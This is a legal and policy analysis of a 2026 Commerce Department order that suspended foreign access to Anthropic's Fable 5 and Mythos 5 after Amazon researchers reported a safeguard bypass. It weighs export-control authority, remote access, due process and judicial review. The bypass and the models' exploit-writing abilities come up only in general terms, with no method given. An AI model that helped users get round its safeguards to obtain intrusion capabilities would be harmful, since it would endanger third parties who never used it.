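Waiting also has risks, and some export lawyers see a quick halt as the careful choice. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, "a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative move". Officials could cut off access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Christakis criticises the secrecy and the haste, but says European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning of this kind.

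Delay can be valuable even if some bypasses are never closed, because defenders can use the time. The official who spoke to Axios wanted models at the Mythos level to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own systems. In August, technology companies warned in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months and that defenders had limited time to prepare. This makes an open bypass more dangerous, but it also makes it more harmful for defenders to go a fortnight without the best tools.

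The case for stopping first is much stronger for a short halt than for a long one. In the invented example, a two-day halt costs $40 million instead of $280 million. It also prevents only two days of harm, so the daily risk needed to justify it is the same. But a short halt lets officials learn more at a lower cost. In two days, testers could try the technique on harder software and on other models, giving officials a much better estimate of p before they decide whether to extend the halt. Anthropic had already compared the report's results with GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June, but Lutnick kept the controls on Fable for 18 days.

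R Street doubts that governments will use such a power with restraint. It asks whether Washington now has a "kill-switch" for American AI companies every time a vulnerability surfaces, whoever reports it. R Street argues that because this administration has used export controls this way once, it or a later one could use them against any company that became inconvenient, without demonstrating harm. Foreign customers, it argues, would then learn not to rely on American models.

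R Street also compares bypasses to ordinary software flaws, which companies routinely patch. This comparison goes too far, because a software flaw mainly endangers the people who run the product, while a bypass endangers people who have never used the model. A developer has no right to accept that risk for them. R Street's worry about selective use is harder to answer. Anthropic was already in open conflict with the Pentagon, and the government had published no criteria that outsiders could use to check whether it would have treated a rival the same way.

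### Who will report the next bypass

A halt may also discourage people from reporting bypasses. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable. Researchers who report a flaw privately usually expect the developer to fix it. If reporting it might instead remove a tool that they or their customers depend on, some will keep quiet. In a hypothetical case, researchers find 20 serious bypasses a year and report 90 per cent of them. If that share falls to 60 per cent, the number of unreported bypasses rises from two to eight, and attackers can still discover all eight.

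The newsletter post *Alexa, Cancel the Future* warns that incentives become distorted when a company's test report can stop a rival's launch. Competitors would have reason to search hard for bypasses, which is useful, but also to exaggerate them to officials. Developers might test their own models less thoroughly to avoid creating a record that could justify a halt. Independent experts have less to gain and may stay away. After Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report and criticised the order, the administration portrayed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios.

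The threat of a halt can also improve developers' behaviour. If quicker cooperation would have averted the order, as people on the government's side say, other companies have a reason to respond faster. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee in July that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part in the voluntary scheme for pre-release testing, S&P Global reported.

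This pressure falls on developers, but many of the reports come from outsiders. Officials could keep the pressure and lose fewer reports by making clear that they suspend models when a developer fails to respond, not just because someone has reported a bypass.

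## Whether export-control law permits such an order

By June 2026 Congress had passed no law for suspending an unsafe AI model, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. Dawn reported that his department did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. Outside lawyers have therefore had to work out the legal argument from his letter and the rules he cited.

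### How an is-informed letter works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which implement the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). A company can usually tell whether it needs a licence by looking up its product and the destination country in public rules. BIS can also impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. S&P Global reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other departments do not have to approve the letter.

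According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), ECRA allows such letters for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to US companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters required licences for dealings with specific customers, and broader public restrictions often followed. A chipmaker that received one could hold back the affected shipments and keep selling to its other customers.

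In his letter, Lutnick required an individual licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's report. Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic could apply for licences through the department's usual online portal, and the requirement would last until a later letter changed or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Individual licences are workable for chip shipments, but hardly so for a service that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

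### The two grounds in the letter

According to Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited one provision of the statute and one of the regulations. The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the Secretary may use interim controls, and the only example is a notice telling someone that an export needs a licence. An is-informed letter is such a notice. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

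However, the provision covers only technology that the government has identified under an earlier subsection. That subsection, in CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the president to run a regular process, including a public comment period, in which several departments decide which technologies qualify. Fable had been public for three days when Lutnick wrote, and none of the lawyers who analysed the order mentions that the government had identified Fable or Mythos this way. Four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process. He could reply that interim controls are meant for emergencies and would be of little use if they had to wait for public comments. That is a reasonable account of why Congress allowed them, but the text still limits them to technology already identified.

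The other ground, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), does not require this step. BIS created it in 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, to keep American products from foreign military-intelligence services. The general rule forbids a company to export an item without a licence if it knows the item is intended for military-intelligence use in certain countries. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) lets BIS act before the exporter has such knowledge, by telling it that specific exports carry an unacceptable risk of such use or diversion.

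Section 4817 could more easily support a worldwide rule because it is not confined to a few hostile countries, but it depends on a process that apparently did not take place. Section 744.22 does not depend on that process, but it concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Lutnick could not make up for what one section lacks by citing the other, because each has its own conditions. Under either section, he also had to show that the EAR cover the models and that letting foreigners use them is an export.

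### Whether a model is an item under the rules

The EAR have long covered software and technology as well as physical goods. Technology here means information, such as the design of a jet engine, that is needed to develop, produce or use another item. Hoefer points out that the policy debates following the 1990s encryption lawsuits settled that governments can control the export of code. Section 744.22 also applies to "any item subject to the EAR", so BIS did not first have to put the models on its control list.

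The government had once put part of such models, their weights, on that list. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an entry for advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations and required a licence to export them to any country unless an exception applied, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

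The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and several commentators on the June order treat the rule as no longer in force after that announcement. BIS formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026, so the entry was probably still in the regulations on 12 June, although BIS was not enforcing it. The entry was not one of the two grounds in Lutnick's letter. Relying on it would have been awkward for an administration that had denounced the rule as a burden on American innovation, and it would have covered only the weights.

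Mayer Brown considers it new for Commerce to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A model does not clearly meet the definition of technology unless it is needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name such an item for Fable and Mythos. The definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters can't have had systems like Fable in mind.

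The government could answer that a model is software, which qualifies without being tied to another item. That argument would be enough for section 744.22, but not for section 4817, which mentions only technology. It would also weaken the government's case on foreigners inside the United States, because the rule on them excludes software in the form that computers run.

Anthropic might also have claimed the exception in section 734.7, which removes published software from the EAR. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a plausible argument. Anyone could use Fable, but people who use a hosted model do not receive the software, and Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the program that runs them. To claim the exception, the company would have had to argue that opening the service to the public published the model. That would be hard to reconcile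 with its better argument, that users of the service receive no part of the model. The exception fits open-weight models much better, because their developers publish the weights. It would not have covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

### Weights, answers and remote access

Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not say which part of them he was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and the order's legality seems to depend on which one applies.

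| What the government might control | Which foreigners receive it | Case for calling it an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Staff who work with them directly | The weights are the technology itself | Ordinary users never get them |
| The answers | Any user | Some answers contain information needed for controlled items | Most answers do not, and the letter named no such item |
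| Remote access | Any user | Users get the benefit of the model and might copy it | BIS had long treated remote access as outside the rules |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export-control law most clearly covers the model's weights. But the weights stay on the company's servers when people use a model over the internet, so controlling them would affect mainly Anthropic's foreign employees. Such a control might also have kept some researchers who could repair the safeguards from working on them. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick released Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and so gave up the legally strongest part of the order early.

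The government could instead argue that the model's answers are exports. If Fable gave a foreign user the design of an intrusion tool whose export the EAR restrict, the user would plainly have received controlled information, whether or not the model itself had been transferred. Rozenshtein thinks this reading arguably covers some outputs. It would not cover a translated poem or a repaired spreadsheet, so to justify banning every answer to every foreigner, the government would also need to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the controlled ones.

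A legal theory based on the model's answers would also require examining the answers Amazon's researchers had obtained. Much of what they obtained was help with finding and repairing flaws, and the controls on intrusion software have exemptions, which Katie Moussouris helped to win, for that kind of defensive work. The exploit demonstration would have been harder to fit within those exemptions. However, Lutnick did not rely on any particular answer, and the Harvard essay objects that answers a model has not yet given are at most something a user could obtain.

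That leaves remote access, which is what the order actually stopped for almost everyone it affected.

### Whether remote use is an export

For a user in Paris, the government must show that Anthropic sent or took the model out of the United States. For a French citizen in Boston, it can instead rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

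BIS had told companies for years that remote access to cloud software fell outside the export rules if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions that took this position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June, and the industry relied on them widely. In guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

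A hosted model resembles cloud software in the respect that mattered to BIS, because the program and the weights stay where they are when a user sends a request and gets an answer. Commerce could argue that AI is different because Fable supplies the skill that a customer renting computing capacity would have to bring. If a foreign intelligence service can get an expert attacker's work from a chat window, withholding the weights does little to keep that ability from it. This is a good reason to want control over remote access, but it does not make using a service a transfer of an item.

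The essay in Harvard Law Review identifies a further problem in a 2016 rule, in which BIS explained what counts as releasing technology. A release must reveal something about the technology, which a brief look at an item does not necessarily do. Theoretical or potential access does not count. An engineer who studies the drawings of a controlled machine has received its technology, but a visitor who watches the machine run behind glass probably has not. Fable's users are closer to the visitor, since they see the model's output but not its weights, design or source code.

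The best reply is that if a rival can rebuild much of a model by training on its answers, a process called distillation, those answers do reveal something about the model. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models, so it could hardly dismiss the danger. According to a single-sourced report discussed by Hoefer, officials feared that a China-linked group with access to Mythos might reverse-engineer or distil it.

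The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which it can run. A skilled engineer can slowly work backwards from object code to something like the source. The EAR nevertheless exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If giving a foreign national in Boston a complete program in object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why letting the same person send questions to a program on a distant server should be one.

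The comparison is imperfect because distillation could be the easier way to copy what is valuable in a model, and because the exclusion of object code applies only inside the United States and so does not cover the user in Paris. Even so, distillation takes a very large number of answers. That risk could justify limits on how much a customer may ask, or checks on suspicious accounts, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a foreigner who sent Fable a single greeting. Fable also had a separate classifier against distillation, and no public account reports that Amazon's technique bypassed it.

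### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress is further evidence that the law did not cover remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). According to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced by Congress Docket, the bill would extend ECRA to a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the government would first have to determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

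The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power, as Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer. WilmerHale adds that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. That request is better evidence that BIS lacked the power than the views of a few legislators are.

Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that there is a gap in the bureau's authority. Latham & Watkins (2026) writes only that some people perceive a gap, and a brief on chip access, IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, describes the bill as clarifying the bureau's authority. A court would also give more weight to the words of ECRA than to a bill that only one chamber has passed. But the bill's supporters and the bureau's advisory opinions both suggest that the gap exists, and the government has not publicly explained why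 both were mistaken.

The bill had still not passed the Senate on 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. It includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Those provisions concern rented chips, so they would not settle whether a foreigner who queries an American model has received an export.

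Even the Remote Access Security Act might not settle the question. The House definition is broad enough to cover both a user in Paris and a French citizen in Boston, provided that the model is a controlled item. The Senate's version is built around "cloud infrastructure services", which IAPS considers too narrow. The term clearly covers renting servers, but it may not cover a finished model that answers questions.

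BIS has gone ahead without the bill. On 19 November it published a rule against remote access by companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of it. But the rule has a connection to exports that Lutnick's letter lacked, because it restricts what owners of advanced chips in data centres abroad may do with them, and those chips have left the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States.

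The rule's effect on individuals is also much narrower. It starts to apply when a data centre gives the listed companies access to the computing power of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips, whereas a single question from one Canadian was enough for the June order to apply.

### The risk of diversion and the worldwide ban

Even if a court accepted that remote use is an export, Lutnick would have needed to find an unacceptable risk that the models would end up with foreign military-intelligence services. The government's case is stronger here, because such a service is an obvious customer for a tool that writes exploits. Mayer Brown, though critical of the order's scope, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding a factual basis in the public record.

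Anthropic's main factual defence, that GPT-5.5 could reproduce Amazon's results, also matters less here than it did in the argument about capability gain. Section 744.22 concerns the risk that a particular item will reach a particular kind of user, and BIS does not have to show that the user has no similar alternative. A chip can need a licence even if a rival company sells an equivalent. The defence is therefore a strong objection to the order as policy, but not a complete legal answer to it.

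The government has not made public the link between the general danger and these users. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were needed. Nor did he say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Officials may have had classified evidence, and the suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have been directly relevant. Amazon's bypass was much weaker support because it showed what a user could get from Fable, but not who the users were.

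Applying the finding to the whole world is harder to defend. Section 744.22 names a handful of countries and lets BIS require licences for specific exports. Lutnick required licences for every export to all foreign recipients, including a Norwegian hospital and a Japanese bank. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Just Security likewise distinguishes the letter's breadth from the letter itself, which is a familiar tool.

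The government can argue that the order has to be broad because users can hide their nationality. An intelligence officer in Moscow can open an account that appears to belong to a shop in Lisbon, and a rule limited to customers who identify themselves as Russian would miss that account. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to make this preventive argument. It is strongest if the safeguards were so weak that almost any account gave access to the dangerous abilities, but the two sides dispute whether they were.

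But stopping spies from posing as ordinary customers does not obviously require a ban on all foreigners, since a spy who can pose as Portuguese can also pose as American. If Anthropic can check identities well enough to tell Americans from foreigners, it can probably also identify many customers in trusted countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, the nearest precedent for a worldwide licence on AI, distinguished between countries in this way. It set a presumption of approval for destinations such as Britain, France and Japan, and allowed some exports without a licence. Lutnick's letter, as published accounts describe it, had no comparable provision.

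The government might instead justify the order's worldwide reach under section 4817. The passage Lutnick cited from that section contains no list of countries, but the government would have to explain how the models had become identified technologies.

### How far the lawyers disagree

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay differ less than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay finds the order's backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein published on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg released the letter, and had to infer its legal basis. He thinks the framework fits weights well and arguably fits some answers, but finds it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The Harvard essay agrees that access to weights is probably a release, and directs most of its criticism at remote use. Export-control experts told Reuters more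 bluntly that the regulations do not control remote access.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the use of export law as unprecedented. Novelty alone does not make an order unlawful, but this new reading also conflicts with what BIS had told companies for more than a decade. On the published arguments, Commerce could probably restrict foreign access to the weights, and perhaps to particular dangerous answers. Its case for cutting off all foreign use of a hosted model is weak, and weaker still if it relies on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries. A customer, Legion LegalTech, has asked a court to set the order aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

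### Other powers the government might have used

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. Kessler later cited the order as the current framework for releases. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company breaks no rule in it by declining to take part, or by releasing a model and then having a dispute with officials. An executive order cannot give an agency power over private companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution has provided, so Lutnick still needed a statute.

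The order may still have influenced other companies. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners, and described this as a temporary step while officials worked out the scheme. It had received no public order like Anthropic's, though it could see what had happened to Anthropic.

BIS could have issued a public control under export law. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items whose permanent treatment BIS is still working out. BIS would identify the technical features that made a model worrying, and every developer could then check whether its own models had them. This would have answered the complaint that Anthropic was singled out, but listing the models would not by itself have made remote use an export.

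The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, comes closer on that point because it covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest, as well as exports. The Treasury has already used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But an exception called the Berman Amendment protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as books and films, and a language model's answers arguably qualify.

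The president would also need a suitable declared emergency. Executive Order 13873 declared one over foreign threats to American communications technology, but its rules target technology entering the country, and agencies acting under it must identify particular foreign adversaries, so a sanction on every foreigner would fit it badly too. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard essay concludes that neither system clearly supports the June order. IEEPA covers services more clearly but protects information from restriction, while ECRA can restrict information but does not clearly cover services.

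### A foreign-user rule for a safeguard that failed for everyone

Export controls depend on who receives something. The danger officials described on 11 and 12 June was that Fable's safeguards could fail, which would happen in the same way for a user in Ohio as for one in Shanghai. A bypass can matter under export law only because it makes the model more useful to a foreign service that gets access.

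The later letters covered the same subject. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" before he released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, Axios reported. Knowing who the customers are is a sensible way to reduce diversion, but it did not repair Fable. Anthropic did that with a new classifier, which works regardless of nationality.

If Anthropic had been able to verify every user's nationality on the evening of 12 June, it could have complied fully with the letter while leaving the bypass open to more than 300 million Americans. An extortion gang of US citizens could have kept using the bypass, while a British researcher trying to close it would have needed a licence. Export law would give the Commerce Secretary no ground to stop a company from offering a model with a universal bypass only to verified citizens, unless the model or its output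 was about to reach a foreigner.

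## Notice, evidence and review for an emergency order

An agency with a clear legal power can still act on a mistake that the company could have quickly corrected. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually requires it to explain its case and hear the reply before acting. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process the government owes by weighing what the affected party could lose, how much extra steps would reduce the risk of a mistake, and how much those steps would burden the government.

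Judges don't put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows how urgency affects the result. Suppose a mistaken halt costs $360 million, and a one-day hearing for the developer would cut the chance of a mistake from 30 to 10 per cent. The hearing is worth $72 million. If each extra day the model stays online carries a 0.025 per cent chance of a $100 billion attack, waiting a day has an expected cost of $25 million, and officials should hold the hearing first. If the daily chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected cost rises to $100 million, and they should suspend the model first and hold the hearing afterwards.

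### Reasons and evidence

In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that officials had violated due process by labelling the company a supply-chain risk without warning. Judge Rita Lin, who issued the ruling on 27 August, wrote that the government must notify an organisation it calls a security risk, disclose the unclassified material it means to rely on and accept at least a written rebuttal. The government can 
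depart from these requirements if it shows a particular need for speed, but a general appeal to national security is not enough.

The same ruling shows how notice can help correct a technical error. The Pentagon, whose whole analysis was a four-page memorandum, mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained in a letter that it has no access to the model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it learned of the Pentagon's reasoning only after it sued.

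Lutnick's June letter named foreign military intelligence services as the feared users but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. An error may have gone uncorrected, since some officials reportedly came to think that the document behind the alarm was misleading. Anthropic had some chance to reply. It had read the report it guessed was the basis for the order, and it argued by phone that other models could do the same things.

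Urgency can justify a short explanation, but even an official with one hour can write a paragraph that identifies the dangerous behaviour, the test that produced it and the change that would end the order. The need for secrecy can justify withholding intelligence sources, such as whatever lay behind the suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. It does not justify withholding Amazon's technique from Anthropic, because Amazon had taken the finding to Anthropic first. Withholding the technique from the public can be justified, because a published description would help others repeat the bypass.

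Congress can receive secret evidence in private. In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. They asked Lutnick 12 questions, including what facts supported the finding about military intelligence and who had prepared the technical evaluations and the reports on red-team tests, in which experts play the attacker. They requested answers by 26 June. Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. Axios reported that on 26 June Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos in a letter crediting Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work on standards for releases, without elaborating on that commitment.

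### A chance to repair the fault

The House members also asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic. Officials say they raised it early on 12 June, while the company's side says they did so four hours and 21 minutes before the letter arrived. Neither account mentions a written demand telling Anthropic what to repair and by when.

Courts sometimes allow the government to act without warning because a warning would defeat the purpose. Lin's example is a suspected terrorist group that would move its money if it knew a freeze was coming. This reasoning hardly applies to a developer, because it cannot hide a public model and its staff have to make the repair. Private notice would not alert attackers either.

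Officials could still skip notice if attackers were already using the bypass or if the developer had refused to act. The government's side says that Anthropic refused. If the company did so after seeing the evidence, it had a chance to respond, and waiting longer would have achieved little. A short written demand with a deadline would have left a record of whether Anthropic refused and what it refused to do.

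### Who else had to agree

Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the procedure in July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. According to S&P Global, he testified that an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Those departments had no formal say in cutting off all foreigners' access to Fable, though they would normally have had a say in whether a single Canadian customer could use it.

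Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call. But when lawmakers asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and pointed to CAISI. It is unclear from the published account of his testimony whether CAISI had tried Amazon's technique before Lutnick signed the letter.

Commerce staff had reportedly tested Fable and cleared it only days before. If Kessler meant that evaluation, something must have changed officials' minds afterwards, probably Amazon's report. If he meant a new evaluation, the department completed it in about a day, which is possible because testers could have tried such a simple technique within hours. The suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos might also have been a separate reason.

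Officials consulted beyond the Commerce Department. The Treasury Secretary spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, and the White House asked the NSA for help. But in an informal consultation, no one has to put an objection in writing. In an emergency, other departments could reasonably review an order within two days after it is issued instead of beforehand.

Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases. But when a Republican member pressed him on the agency's policies, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

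S&P Global reported that Kessler also warned developers who stay out of the government's voluntary testing scheme that BIS could restrict their models. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt dangerous activities, Perez (2026) notes that the executive order behind the scheme expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Kessler's warning still gives companies a reason to treat the scheme as compulsory, even though it lacks the notice and appeals that a compulsory scheme would normally include.

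### Equal treatment and the suspicion of retaliation

The House members asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers. Just Security said it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, and suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, how a company could remove it and whether other models were likely to pose it.

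Unequal treatment may come from haste rather than retaliation, which means punishing a company for what it has said. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for an action that would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

Judge Lin found retaliation in the Pentagon case based partly on officials' statements. Defense Secretary Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and he and the president announced their measures the day after Amodei publicly defended the company's position. Pentagon officials also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, the company they portrayed as a saboteur.

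The evidence about the June order points mostly the other way. The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and officials asked for a repair or withdrawal before sending the letter. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and the published excerpts contain nothing like Hegseth's language. Commerce lifted its controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued. OpenAI was under pressure too. Perez reports that it delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request.

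Retaliation does not seem to have been the main motive, but there are still grounds for suspicion. Hegseth treated the order as vindication, and a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had triggered it. Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties while OpenAI received only a request, although OpenAI had complied and its model was not yet public. It is hard to tell whether months of hostility made officials quicker to read disagreement as refusal.

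In an emergency, officials can be justified in acting first on the model with the reported bypass, because nobody can test every rival in a day. But urgency does not justify going 18 days without comparing that model with its rivals, especially after Anthropic had named GPT-5.5 as equally capable on the tasks in Amazon's report. Suspending every model would not by itself have made the order fair, because officials would have needed evidence about each one. Perez recounts how a court blocked the six-month ban on deepwater drilling that followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

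### A time limit

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice". The House members asked what criteria he would use to lift it, how long that would take and who would decide. The published accounts of the letter contain no such criteria.

Other emergency powers are narrower. Perez notes that under the Clean Air Act the environmental regulator can issue an order on its own authority when a lawsuit is impracticable, but the order can last at most 60 days. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act.

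Officials know least on the first day of an emergency, so urgency is a reason to give an order an early expiry date. If the June order had required Lutnick to renew it after a week with written findings, officials would have had to test the technique or let the order expire. They might have renewed it automatically, so someone outside the department should review the findings.

The export regulations are little help here. They let a company appeal many BIS decisions to the under secretary who runs the bureau. In June, an appeal would have required that under secretary, Kessler, to review a letter from his own superior.

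### Why no court ruled on the order

Courts usually review agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, badly explained or outside the agency's powers. But the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), at 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts functions under the statute from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore cannot ordinarily ask a court to strike down an is-informed letter merely because the evidence was weak.

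A company under such an order can still bring constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must clearly state its intent to exclude them. Anthropic could have claimed a denial of due process, or retaliation for its speech. The government would have answered the due process claim by arguing that nobody has a right to export. Anthropic could have replied that the order also cut it off from foreigners living in the United States and from its own staff.

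A company can also argue that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, but this is much harder to prove than an ordinary legal error. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed such claims only when an agency has gone entirely beyond its authority and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Commerce's argument that remote use of a model is an export may be weak, but it might still be enough to defeat such a claim.

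Anthropic, the company with the best claim, did not sue. It was negotiating for its models' return and had filed confidentially to list its shares. A lawsuit might not have restored the models sooner. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a temporary injunction 17 days later. If it had sued over the June order on Monday 15 June and the court had taken as long, the ruling would have come on 2 July, a day after Fable returned.

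In a parallel challenge, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A customer sued over the June order instead. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June. Its software developers include Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. It said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

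To have standing, the right to bring a case, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable. The order plainly barred Anthropic from serving Legion's Canadian staff. Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, but courts can hold the government responsible for a company's predictable response to an order.

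Legion probably had standing, but it would have struggled to win. Part of its case relied on the APA, so it would have faced ECRA's exemption. It would also have had trouble proving existential harm from losing a model that had been public for three days, while Anthropic's other models stayed online. Foreign customers abroad, whom the order named directly, were in a worse position because foreigners outside the United States generally cannot claim U.S. constitutional rights.

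Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

The government can often end a case by withdrawing the policy being challenged. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), a company had challenged the State Department's policy of refusing its applications to export arms. While the appeal was pending, the department wrote that it would end the policy. The judges dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained, and vacated the lower court's ruling. They left open whether the APA applies to refusals of arms-export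 licences, the question that mattered to other exporters.

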